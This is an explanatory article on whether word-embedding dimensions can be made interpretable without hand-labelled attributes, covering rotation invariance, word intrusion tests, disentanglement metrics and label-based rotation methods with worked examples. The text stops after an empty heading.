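# Whether the Dimensions of Word Embeddings Can Be Made Interpretable Without Hand-Labelled Words

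## Word vectors and what it means to interpret a dimension

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from the words that tend to appear near that word in a large body of text. Systems for search, translation and sentiment analysis use these lists as input. Each position in the list is a dimension, and Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, say that 300 dimensions is perhaps the most common length. A whole vector carries a good deal of meaning, since words with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, but a reader usually can't find any meaning in a single dimension. For example, a reader can't tell what a value of 0.31 in position 112 of the vector for "goose" means.

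Researchers have tried to give the dimensions meaning in two ways. Some tie sections of the vector to attributes, such as "animal" or "location", that people have already labelled words with. Others use a statistical criterion to find factors in the vectors without labelling any words, and name the factors afterwards. A factor is a source of variation among words, such as whether a word names an animal. Labelling takes labour and can only bring out attributes that somebody thought of in advance, so an approach without labels would be very useful if it worked. Whether it can work depends partly on how the vectors arise and partly on what counts as an interpretable dimension.

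### From neighbouring words to angles

The two most widely used programs are word2vec and GloVe. Both rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings.

word2vec gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one, the context vector, for its appearances as a neighbour of other words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced its usual training rule, negative sampling. The program moves through the text and, for each word and each neighbour within a few positions, raises the dot product of the word's vector with the neighbour's context vector. (To get a dot product, multiply two vectors position by position and add up the results.) At the same step it draws between 2 and 20 words at random and lowers their dot products with the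 word. "Goose" and "duck" share many neighbours, so the same context vectors pull on both and the two end up close together. That last step is intuition more than theorem, and Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, say they know of no formal proof of it. They do prove where each dot product settles if the vectors have enough dimensions:

$$w \cdot c = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k$$

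Here $w$ is the word's vector, $c$ is the neighbour's context vector, and $k$ is the number of random words per step. The fraction compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started instead from a table of how often words occur near each other. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about a twelfth as likely. For "water" and "fashion", which do not help distinguish ice from steam, the ratio was close to one. GloVe therefore fits the vectors so that the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector, plus a constant for each, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. Rare pairs get less weight. The method is still in use. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained it on a 2024 copy of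 Wikipedia, a news archive and a large collection of web text and books.

Users usually compare two words by the angle between their vectors. The cosine of that angle is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. On the GloVe project page, Stanford NLP lists the words nearest to "frog" as "frogs", "toad", and then "litoria", "leptodactylidae" and "rana", which are scientific names for frogs. The cosine ignores length because, as *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) explains for vectors of raw counts, a frequent word gets a long vector and a rare word a short one, even if the two are synonyms. This removes only part of the effect of frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that in word2vec, GloVe and a third program, fastText, randomly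 drawn pairs of very frequent words still had higher cosines on average than other pairs.

### Why a single dimension starts out meaningless

A rotation turns the axes of the space without changing the lengths of word vectors or the angles between them. (Reflections do the same, and count as rotations here.) In a two-dimensional example with four words and invented numbers, dimension 1 separates animals from vehicles, and dimension 2 separates large things from small ones. We then rotate everything by 45 degrees.

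| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 1, rotated | Dimension 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| mouse | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| truck | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| bicycle | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The rotation leaves the cosines of all six word pairs unchanged, so similarities alone cannot distinguish the two versions. For example, the cosine of "elephant" and "mouse" is still 0, and that of "elephant" and "bicycle" is still −1. But dimension 1 now runs from "mouse" to "truck", with "elephant" and "bicycle" tied in the middle, and nobody would call that "animal" or "size".

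Rotating the word vectors and the context vectors together leaves every dot product between them unchanged. Word2vec and GloVe both fit these dot products, so their training objectives do not favour one rotation over another. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the same holds for any invertible map of the word vectors, including stretching, as long as the context vectors undergo the compensating map. In 300 dimensions, such a map has 90,000 free parameters, of which rotations account for 44,850. Most of the rest change the cosines between word vectors.

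*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common penalty on large values rules out stretching the vectors but not rotating them. Every word's vector averages to zero over all the equally good solutions, because each solution has a mirror image that fits the text just as well. Yrjänäinen and colleagues solve this by holding a few context vectors at preset values. This makes the vectors unique, but almost any preset values will do, so the uniqueness doesn't give the dimensions meaning.

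The raw axes of GloVe vectors are not quite an arbitrary choice, however. Stanford NLP shows that the vectors have visible bands along individual dimensions, and attributes them to multiplication happening position by position. But the bands follow word frequency, and Stanford NLP considers a linguistic origin unlikely.

Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, asked what happens when the same model trains twice. Write the word vectors of the two runs, scaled to length one, as the rows of matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$. The table of all cosines is then $MM^T$. Suppose that the two runs give nearly the same cosines, so that $M_1M_1^T \approx M_2M_2^T$. Any such matrix splits into $M = U\Sigma V^T$, the singular value decomposition, in which $V$ is a rotation, while $U$ and $\Sigma$ depend only on $MM^T$. The runs therefore share $U$ and $\Sigma$ and differ in $V$ alone,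 which gives

$$M_2 \approx M_1 V_1 V_2^T.$$

Two rotations in a row make a rotation, so the second run is nearly a rotated copy of the first. Zobnin assumes that the cosines agree and that the singular values, the entries on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, are non-zero and all different. The argument depends mostly on the cosines agreeing, which has to be checked on actual training runs. The singular values' being different matters for identifying individual axes.

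He trained two fastText models on the Russian Wikipedia and collected, for each dimension, the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. In the raw coordinates, the two runs had few of these words in common. After he rotated each run's vectors to their principal axes, the directions along which the vectors vary most, the words for the leading dimensions overlapped far more. Later dimensions had nearly equal singular values and remained unstable across runs. Some axes can therefore be recovered from the data, given a rule for choosing them.

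It is less clear whether the favoured axes mean anything. Zobnin scores a dimension by multiplying each pair of words' two values on it by their cosine similarity, then summing over all pairs, so a dimension scores well when similar words have similar values. The total score across all dimensions is the same under any rotation, so by this measure a rotation can make some dimensions more interpretable only by making others less so. The measure does not use human judgements, and Zobnin left the comparison with them to later work.

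### Independence, coherence and match with a concept

"Interpretable" covers several properties, and in practice an embedding can have some without the others. *SCDTour* (2025), a method for detecting changes in word meaning, defines it as the ability to assign human meanings to individual axes. This is roughly what most people want, but researchers tend to optimise something else and hope that it produces such axes.

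Two dimensions are statistically independent if the value on one gives no information about the value on the other. In the table's original columns, knowing that a word names an animal gives no information about its size. The rotated columns are also uncorrelated, but a word at 1.41 on one dimension must be at 0 on the other, so the two are dependent. Maximizing independence would therefore select the original axes, while rewarding zeros would select the rotated ones.

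A single dimension is coherent if its top words, those with the highest values, seem to belong together. Researchers can check this with a word intrusion test, in which a judge must spot an outsider planted among the top words. Matching a concept is a stricter requirement, because the dimension has to follow something people can name, such as "is an animal", across the whole vocabulary. A dimension whose twenty top words are all animals is coherent, but it doesn't match that concept if most other animals in the vocabulary score near zero.

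Making dimensions independent does not always make them interpretable. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applied independent component analysis, which turns the axes until they are as independent as possible, to text-embedding models. It then looked up the words with the highest and lowest values on the dimensions that stood out. These words formed a clear group for some datasets but no recognisable category for others.

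Two concepts can also be easy to name without being independent. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fruit, whose type and colour are different concepts, although knowing that a fruit is a banana makes its colour much easier to guess. A dimension can also be coherent without representing a concept that anyone was looking for. One of Zobnin's leading dimensions was for Wikipedia authors and the vocabulary of Wikipedia discussion pages, which is easy to name but describes where the text came from.

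In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) argue from such gaps that independent and informative dimensions need not be interpretable, so a model should be given a set of predefined concepts. Opponents of this view can reply that a person may supply the concept after the dimension is found. That reply holds only if the dimension follows the concept closely enough for the name to be accurate.

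### Modularity and compactness

A representation is called "disentangled" when it keeps factors separate. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) divides disentanglement into three properties. A representation is modular if each dimension carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor takes up only one or a few dimensions, and explicit if a simple formula recovers the factors from the vector.

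The four words show how these differ. Rotation keeps all the information in the vectors but changes how it is spread across the dimensions. Before the rotation, dimension 1 carries one bit of information about animal versus vehicle and none about size, so Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score gives it a perfect 1. Afterwards it carries half a bit about each, and the score falls to 0. Compactness also falls, since telling animals from vehicles now takes both dimensions. Explicitness is unchanged, because a positive sum of the two rotated values still indicates an animal. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports the same pattern in a constructed test, where rotating a disentangled code left its informativeness at 1.00 but lowered its modularity and compactness scores to 0.40 each.

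Opinions differ on how much compactness matters. Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their definition because some factors need more than one dimension. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, but its sine and cosine, stored in two dimensions, change smoothly. For word vectors, the usual compromise is to let a factor have a group of dimensions. In *Explaining Word Embeddings via Disentangled Representation*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2020) reserve a group, called a sub-embedding, for each attribute. In the Animal sub-embedding, the neighbours of "turkey" are "geese", "flock" and "goose"; in the Location sub-embedding, they are "Greece", "Cyprus" and "Ankara".

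Correlated factors remain a problem under any of these definitions. If fruit type and colour are correlated, a dimension that tracks one perfectly will also carry information about the other and so score lower on modularity.

### Where human labels can enter

Liao and colleagues use labels to fit their model. People have labelled words as animals, locations and so on, and the program looks for a rotation that gathers the information about each label into its own section of the vector. Rotating the vectors doesn't change the similarities between words.

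Labels can also enter less visibly after training, when someone uses them to choose among finished models. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) calls this "unsupervised training with supervised model selection". Image models are trained without labels, and 100 to 1000 labelled examples are then used to choose which to keep. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that even a very small number of noisy labels was enough to make this choice, and that using the labels in training gave even better results.

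Most measures of disentanglement also need labels for scoring. Computing how much a dimension reveals about "animal" requires knowing which words are animals. Finally, a person or a language model may read the top words of a finished dimension and name it.

"Without manually labelled attributes" rules out using labels to fit models or choose among them, because both uses help determine which axes the user gets. It permits using labels to score a model, provided that nobody uses the scores to pick a better one. It also permits naming dimensions, although a name can be wrong. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) acknowledges that its name for one dimension, "technical-vs-sacred", came from a list of twenty words and not from a check against an outside classification.

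In the same work, human ratings influenced the result before any fitting began, in a way this rule does not catch. The vocabulary came from a collection of words chosen to span the range from unpleasant to pleasant. As a result, the strongest direction in the vectors partly followed pleasantness, even though a standard method found it without any labels.

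## How a dimension is tested for disentanglement and meaning

Researchers usually test a dimension by having people look at its top words, which requires no labels. Other tests compare the dimension with labelled categories or factors.

### The word intrusion test

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised the word intrusion test for topic models, which find recurring themes in a collection of documents and give every word a probability within each theme. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder from outside the topic, shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that did not belong. Most people readily pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they tend to guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". Eight paid workers judged each topic, and the topic's score was the share of them who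 found the intruder.

Researchers now run the same test on word vectors. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used a typical version to test their sparse autoencoder:

1. Sort the vocabulary by its values on one dimension and take the four highest words.
2. Draw an intruder at random from the words that are in the bottom half of this dimension and in the top 10% of at least one other.
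3. Shuffle the five words and show them to three judges.
4. Take the word that at least two judges picked as the answer. If all three picked different words, choose one of the three at random.
5. Repeat for a sample of dimensions, and report the percentage for which the answer was the intruder.

The intruder must have a low value on the dimension being tested, which makes it unlikely to belong to the same group as the top words. It must also have a high value on some other dimension, which makes it a typical member of another group, so judges can't reject it merely for being rare.

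A judge who guesses among five words finds the intruder 20% of the time, or 17% with the six words of the original test. A vote among three guessing judges is no more accurate, since guessing favours no word over another. Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 dimensions from each embedding. With that many, pure guessing would usually score between about 15% and 25%, so a score of 24% is no evidence that the dimensions mean anything.

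Many embeddings have negative values as well as positive ones, so the lowest words on a dimension may also form a group. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) therefore tested the four highest and the four lowest words separately, which gave 1,024 tests for 512 dimensions. Musil and Mareček expected most dimensions to have a meaning in only one direction, so they treated about 50% as the maximum score, although lucky guesses in the meaningless directions could raise the score by up to ten percentage points. A score of 45% would be close to the maximum in their version but mediocre for an embedding like SPINE, which has no negative values and needs only one test per dimension. They also counted how often all three judges picked the intruder, which would happen by chance only once in 125 tests.

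Other versions of the test change what the judge sees or how the judge can answer. *Word Equations* (2020) ran it with and without the dimension's label as a hint. In one question, the hint "ant" appeared above "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants". With the hint, the judge's success depends partly on whether the label fits the words. In *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), judges could mark each word with a minus, a plus or a plus-minus, so they could record that they were hesitating, or that they saw no outsider or no group.

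None of these versions requires attribute labels. People see the words only after training, and nobody has to decide in advance which groups should appear.

### Replacing the judges

Human judgements are expensive. To compare six embeddings, Subramanian and colleagues had to collect 5,400 answers. One way to avoid this cost is to measure how far the intruder lies from the top words. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, took the top five words of each dimension and drew 100 intruders under the two conditions above. They then calculated

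$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{InterDist}}{\text{IntraDist}}$$

IntraDist is the average distance between pairs of top-word vectors. To get InterDist, Oyama and colleagues averaged each intruder's distance to the five top words and kept the largest of the 100 averages. A high score means that the top words are close together compared with their distance from that intruder. But because InterDist uses the most distant of 100 intruders, even five unrelated words would usually score above 1. The score can rank dimensions, which is how they used it, but it has no natural pass mark like the 20% of the human test.

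A language model can also replace the human judge. Musil and Mareček asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, "Which word does not fit the following group of words?" and requested a one-word answer. Since extra questions cost little, they drew the four words at random from the top 20 and made five different tests for each direction of each dimension. GPT-3.5 was biased toward words at certain positions in the list, so they asked each question five times, rotating the words so that the intruder occupied each position once, and counted a success if the model found it at least three times.

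This rule lowers the chance of passing a test from 20% to about 6% for a model that guesses afresh each time. A model that always picked the second word would be right once in five and fail every test. The language model's percentages are therefore on a slightly different scale from the human ones, although both are higher for ICA dimensions than for raw word2vec dimensions.

### Matching dimensions to word categories

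Zobnin's score, like the distance ratio, is computed entirely from the embedding. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) object in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* that such scores need not reflect how people interpret words. They wanted a test that needed no judges but still rested on human judgement, so they compared dimensions with categories that people had already drawn up.

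SEMCAT is a collection of 6,559 words in 110 categories, including metals, jobs, cooking and geography, with an average of 91 words per category. It draws on 168 word lists from an educational website, but leaves out lists whose words share only a grammatical trait, such as being adverbs, and some very specific lists. It includes only words among the 50,000 most frequent in the English Wikipedia. The categories are loose, so cooking includes "oil", "bake" and "dough".

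Şenel and colleagues then trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and measured how strongly each dimension represented each category of words, such as jobs or cars. The average value of a category's words is not enough to show this. Job words had similar averages on dimensions 221 (0.38) and 57 (0.44), but the whole vocabulary averaged 0.37 on dimension 221 and −0.05 on dimension 57, so only dimension 57 set jobs apart. Comparing averages can also miss a pattern. On dimension 133, car words averaged −0.08 and the vocabulary −0.04, but the car words were much more tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of 0.15 against 0.35.

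The Bhattacharyya distance registers both kinds of difference. If the category's words have mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ on a dimension, and all other words have $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$, it is

$$\frac{1}{4}\ln\left(\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}+2\right)\right)+\frac{1}{4}\,\frac{(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

The first term grows when the spreads differ, and the second grows when the averages differ. For car words on dimension 133, the figures above give a distance of about 0.16, nearly all from the first term. The largest of the 33,000 distances was 0.63.

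Most categories were spread over many dimensions. Mathematics was mostly concentrated in a few, but tools and animals were scattered widely. Dimension 2 mainly represented the sciences, dimension 45 combined housing, rooms and the sciences, and dimension 6 weakly represented many categories. A second GloVe model with a different random start gave similar results overall.

A large distance does not guarantee that a person would recognise the category. Car words bunched around the middle of a dimension, for example, could produce a large distance but would never appear among its top words. Şenel and colleagues therefore also defined an interpretability score that depends on the words at the two ends. A category of $n$ words is scored by the percentage of its words found among the $5n$ highest words on the dimension or among the $5n$ lowest, whichever is larger. The dimension's score is its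 best result over all 110 categories, and the embedding's score is the average over its dimensions. The multiplier of 5 is a choice; 1 would be the strictest, and they tried values up to 10.

Ordinary GloVe vectors scored 12.0%, and vectors of random numbers scored 5.1%. For a category of average size, 12% means that 11 of its 91 words are among the 455 at one end of the dimension. Chance alone would put about one there, but random vectors reach 5.1% because each dimension's score is the best of 220, one for each category and direction. The GloVe vectors therefore did better than chance, but most of their dimensions are far from being ones a reader could name. Şenel and colleagues also used the distances to build vectors with one dimension per category. These scored 71.3%, though they were tested on the same categories used to build them.

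Labels are needed only to compute the score, and the same categories can be used to score any number of embeddings. The score depends on which categories are on the list. With 30 categories chosen at random, GloVe scored 8.4% instead of 12.0%, because each dimension had fewer chances of a match. A dimension that captures a category missing from the list, such as surnames, may get a low score even if its meaning is clear to a reader.

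### Scores that compare dimensions with known factors

The category score rewards a dimension for its best match and ignores whatever else the dimension carries. Disentanglement scores take account of the other factors too. Three common ones are modularity, the mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement. (DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which it scores separately.)

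The four words from the earlier example are enough to calculate all three by hand. Dimension 1 again separates animals from vehicles, and dimension 2 separates large things from small ones. Dimension 3 is the first rotated column, with "mouse" at 1.41, "truck" at −1.41 and the other two words at 0. The factors are "animal" and "large". Each is true of two of the four words, so knowing either one gives one bit of information.

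| Dimension | Bits about "animal" | Bits about "large" | Weight for "animal" | Weight for "large" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The bits measure mutual information, which is how much knowing a word's value on the dimension reduces uncertainty about the factor. Dimension 3 has half a bit about each factor because only half the words have a value (1.41 or −1.41) that determines the factor.

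Modularity goes through the table row by row. For a dimension $j$ and $M$ factors, it is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq *} I(i,j)^2}{(M-1)\,I(*,j)^2}$$

where $I(i,j)$ is the information about factor $i$ and $*$ marks the factor that the dimension carries most about. Dimensions 1 and 2 score $1-0/1=1$. Dimension 3 scores $1-0.25/0.25=0$. The average is 0.67.

For each factor's column, the mutual information gap is the highest number of bits minus the second-highest, divided by the factor's entropy, which is one bit here. The gap is $(1-0.5)/1=0.5$ for both "animal" and "large", so the average is 0.5. A big gap means that one dimension carries far more information about the factor than any other does, so this is a measure of compactness.

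DCI relies on a trained predictor. The program learns to predict each factor from all the dimensions together and records how much weight each dimension receives. The weights in the table come from a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They are rounded and assume a very light penalty. Dimension 1 predicts "animal" perfectly and dimension 2 predicts "large" perfectly, so dimension 3 gets no weight. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of dimension $j$'s weight that goes to factor $i$, the dimension's disentanglement is

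$$D_j = 1+\sum_i p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij}$$

A dimension's disentanglement score is 1 if all its weight goes to one factor and 0 if the weight is evenly divided among the factors. The overall score is the average across dimensions, weighted by each dimension's total weight. If dimensions 1 and 2 each score 1 and the lasso gives dimension 3 no weight, the overall score is 1. A random forest, the usual alternative to the lasso, could give dimension 3 some weight and lower the score.

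The same three dimensions score 0.67 on modularity, 0.5 on the gap and 1 on DCI. Modularity is below 1 because dimension 3 mixes two factors, and the gap is below 1 because each factor also appears in a second dimension. DCI is 1 because a dimension that the predictor doesn't need has no effect on it.

DCI disentanglement and modularity also differ in how much they penalise a dimension for small weights on extra factors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives an example with eleven factors, in which each dimension puts 0.8 of its weight on one factor and 0.02 on each of the other ten. DCI disentanglement is only 0.6. If the same figures were bits of information, modularity would be above 0.99, because it squares them and the small ones become negligible. In another of the paper's examples, one of two dimensions splits its weight nine to one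 between two factors and scores 0.53 by itself, but the overall DCI score is 0.957 because that dimension carries only an eleventh of the total weight.

A meaningless representation can score above zero. Carbonneau and colleagues gradually replaced a perfect eight-factor representation with random noise. When only noise was left, DCI disentanglement with a lasso was still above 0.3, and modularity was also too high. They explain that a lasso leaves a few accidental weights that look like clean matches, and that modularity divides by the dimension's largest value even if that value is tiny. A score of 0.3 should therefore be compared with the score of random or unrotated vectors. Programs usually estimate mutual information by sorting values into bins, and the result depends on the number of bins.

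The choice of score can change which model ranks highest. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of an image model on each of two datasets and ranked them with each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated.

All three scores require a list of known factors, and the choice of factors matters as much as the labels. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that a set of rectangles can be described by length and width, but also by diagonal and width. A dimension that follows the diagonal perfectly counts as mixed if the list contains length and width instead of diagonal and width. A low score can therefore mean that the method found different factors from the ones on the list. The same applies when Liao and colleagues test their sub-embeddings by classifying labelled attributes.

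### Testing one contrast across all dimensions

Labelled examples can also come in pairs. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) looked for the dimensions that change when a sentence is changed in one respect. They used sentence vectors from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, but the same procedure could work on pairs of words such as "walk" and "walked".

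Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each of nine contrasts. One negation pair, for example, was "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". The other contrasts were tense, voice, definiteness ("the bird" or "a bird"), quantity, factuality ("is" or "could be"), intensifiers, polarity ("passed" or "failed") and synonyms. A tenth set, made up of unrelated sentences, served as a control. More than 99% of the pairs in a manually checked sample differed in the intended way and were in the right order.

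Each dimension then went through three analyses:

- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between the two sentences of each pair, ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If a dimension does not respond to the contrast, positive and negative differences should balance. A small p-value indicates a consistent shift.
- Mutual information measures how well the dimension's value, sorted into ten bins, reveals which of the two sentences it came from.
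- Recursive feature elimination trains a classifier on all dimensions, removes the least useful ones and repeats this until 20 are left.

Karwa and Singh rescaled the three results and combined them, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, into an Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score between 0 and 1. In BERT, dimension 180 scored 1.0 for definiteness. Dimension 544 scored 0.9987 for negation, and 13 dimensions scored at least 0.8 for that property. The highest score for the control pairs was 0.37. For synonyms, one dimension scored 0.88 and the rest scored much lower, but this result means little because the order of the words in each pair is arbitrary.

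To check the scores, they trained classifiers to tell the two sentences of a pair apart. With all 768 dimensions of BERT, the negation classifier was right 99% of the time. The 11 dimensions with the highest EDI scores were enough to reach 95% of that accuracy, while the 100 with the lowest scores gave an accuracy of only 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Reaching 95% of the full accuracy took 4 dimensions for factuality, 8 for polarity, 30 for voice and 392 for synonyms.

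Despite these small numbers, each contrast is also visible in many other dimensions, so the vectors are far from compact in the sense used above. Karwa and Singh trained classifiers to detect one contrast from the 25 top dimensions for another. Classifiers using the top dimensions for tense detected negation with 91% accuracy. Those using the 25 top dimensions for the control, which had been selected using unrelated sentences, detected tense with 91.5% accuracy. A high EDI score therefore identifies a dimension where a contrast is easy to see, but doesn't show that the contrast is confined to that dimension.

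### Scoring a written description

The tests described so far either leave the dimension unnamed or compare it with a name from a list. When a language model writes the name, the name needs its own test. Researchers usually check whether someone who knows only the name can predict which words have high values on the dimension. They use this test mostly for sparse autoencoders, whose features are inactive (zero) for most inputs, but it works for any dimension once they decide how high a value must be to count as active.

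A language model first reads a sample of words for which the feature is active, often with the values attached, and writes a short description of the feature. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, then gets the description and new words without their values, and predicts either whether the feature is active for each word or how strongly. A program compares these predictions with the true values. The score can be the percentage correct if the predictions are yes-or-no, and is usually the correlation with the true values if they are strengths.

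Suppose a feature is active for "goose", "duck" and "heron", and the model describes it as "birds". The new words are five other waterbirds, for which the feature is active, and five words for which it is inactive: "sparrow", "eagle", "trout", "harbour" and "bicycle". From this description, the second model predicts activity for all seven birds and gets 8 of 10 words right. The description "waterbirds" would get all 10. If "carburettor" and "Tuesday" replaced "sparrow" and "eagle", both descriptions would score 10. The inactive words therefore have to include some that are close in meaning to the active ones, so that the test can distinguish a precise description from a loose one.

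This test doesn't require attribute labels, because the feature's own values provide the right answers. It also covers more than a word intrusion test, since the new words can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, not only from the top of the list. But a low score may mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that it has one the first model failed to describe.

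## The case for labelled attributes

People who label words first do not have to work out afterwards what a dimension means. If they mark some words as animals and reserve a section of the vector for that attribute, they know in advance what the section should represent. They choose the concept themselves instead of leaving the choice to a statistical criterion. They can also check the result by holding back some labelled words and testing whether the section classifies them correctly.

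A few labelled words can be enough to sort a whole vocabulary by an attribute such as sentiment. In *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016), Rothe, Ebert and Schütze rotated 400-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Twitter until one dimension ran from negative to positive words. "#blessed" and "#happy" were among the ten most positive words, although the labelled list contained no hashtags. Their program takes pairs of labelled words and moves the two words apart on the sentiment dimension if their labels differ, or closer together if their labels match. After every step, it replaces the transformation matrix with the nearest rotation.

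Testing on held-back words also shows when the vectors hardly contain a concept. For English news vectors, the ranking of held-back words by sentiment or concreteness had a Kendall correlation of 0.62 with the human labels (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). For word frequency, the correlation was only 0.36.

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, replaced the gradual search with a formula. Let $d_{vw}$ be the difference between the vectors of words $v$ and $w$, and $l$ the label. They build the matrix

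$$A=\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{l(v)\neq l(w)} d_{vw}d_{vw}^T-\alpha_{=}\sum_{l(v)=l(w)} d_{vw}d_{vw}^T$$

where the two $\alpha$ are weights, and look for the direction $q$ of length one that makes $q^TAq$ as large as possible. The answer is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue. Unless two eigenvalues tie for largest, the vectors and the labels fix this direction completely, apart from its sign. Word similarities alone leave the axes open to any rotation, so the labels supply exactly what is missing.

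*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this design, applying it to image models. Each labelled attribute has one direction, and a set of unlabelled directions at right angles to these represents everything else.

### Learning which dimensions belong to an attribute

In these methods, a person decides in advance how many dimensions a property gets. Liao and colleagues let training determine the number. They start from a matrix $X$ with one 300-dimensional GloVe vector per row, and a yes-or-no label for each word and attribute. They multiply $X$ by a matrix $W$ to get new vectors $Z = XW$. They require that $WW^T = I$, which makes $W$ a rotation and so preserves the similarities between words. They train $W$ together with a classifier and a reconstruction layer for each attribute, and with a set of dropout rates.

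The classifier is a logistic regression that predicts whether a word has the attribute. Liao and colleagues want a section to have high mutual information with its attribute, and they use the classifier's predictions to estimate that mutual information.

The reconstruction layer handles only words that have the attribute. It takes the same input as the classifier and is trained to rebuild the word's original 300 numbers. The squared error, multiplied by 1/300, counts towards the loss. Liao and colleagues found that this layer improved the sections, probably because one dimension is enough to separate animals from everything else, but rebuilding the vector for "goose" also requires the information that distinguishes a goose from a rat.

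The dropout rates determine which dimensions make up a section. Each dimension has a separate rate $p$, between 0 and 1, for each attribute. The program multiplies the dimension's value by a random number with mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$ before passing it to the classifier and the reconstruction layer for that attribute. At a rate of 0.1, the random number has a standard deviation of a third, so a value of 2 usually ends up between about 1.3 and 2.7. At a rate of 0.9, the standard deviation is 3, and the same value usually ends up between −4 and 8, which makes the dimension nearly useless for that attribute.

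This technique is called variational dropout. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, gave every weight in a network its own dropout rate. As *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, users can delete the weights with the highest rates after training and keep a much smaller network. Liao and colleagues select dimensions in the same way, forming the Animal section from those with a rate below 50% for "animal". Users can lower the threshold to 10% for a purer section or raise it to 70% for a fuller one.

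People therefore choose the attributes, label the words, and set both the threshold and the size of the "unseen" section, which is meant to hold everything unrelated to the attributes. Liao and colleagues set aside some dimensions for this section at the start and keep those dimensions' dropout rates above 50% for every attribute. Training assigns the remaining dimensions to attributes, which determines the length of each section. The Adjective section, for example, ended up with 23 dimensions and the Adverb section with 29.

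One more term in the loss is supposed to stop two attributes from sharing a dimension. Write $P_i = 1 - p_i$ for how far attribute $i$ uses the dimension. The program minimises

$$\sum_i \log P_i + \beta\left(\sum_i P_i - 1\right)^2$$

with $\beta = 1$. For two attributes, the formula gives these values:

| $P$ for "animal" | $P$ for "location" | Sum of logarithms | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
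| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 | 0 | −4.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −9.21 | 0.96 | −8.25 |

This loss term is lower for a dimension that only "animal" uses than for one that both attributes share, as intended. But it is lower still for a dimension that neither attribute uses. It can fall without limit, because the logarithms go to minus infinity as the two values shrink, while the penalty for using too little never exceeds 1. Minimizing this term alone would empty every section, so the prediction and reconstruction terms have to keep dimensions in use. Both of those terms get worse when noise is large relative to the values they depend on.

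### Separate sections for separate senses

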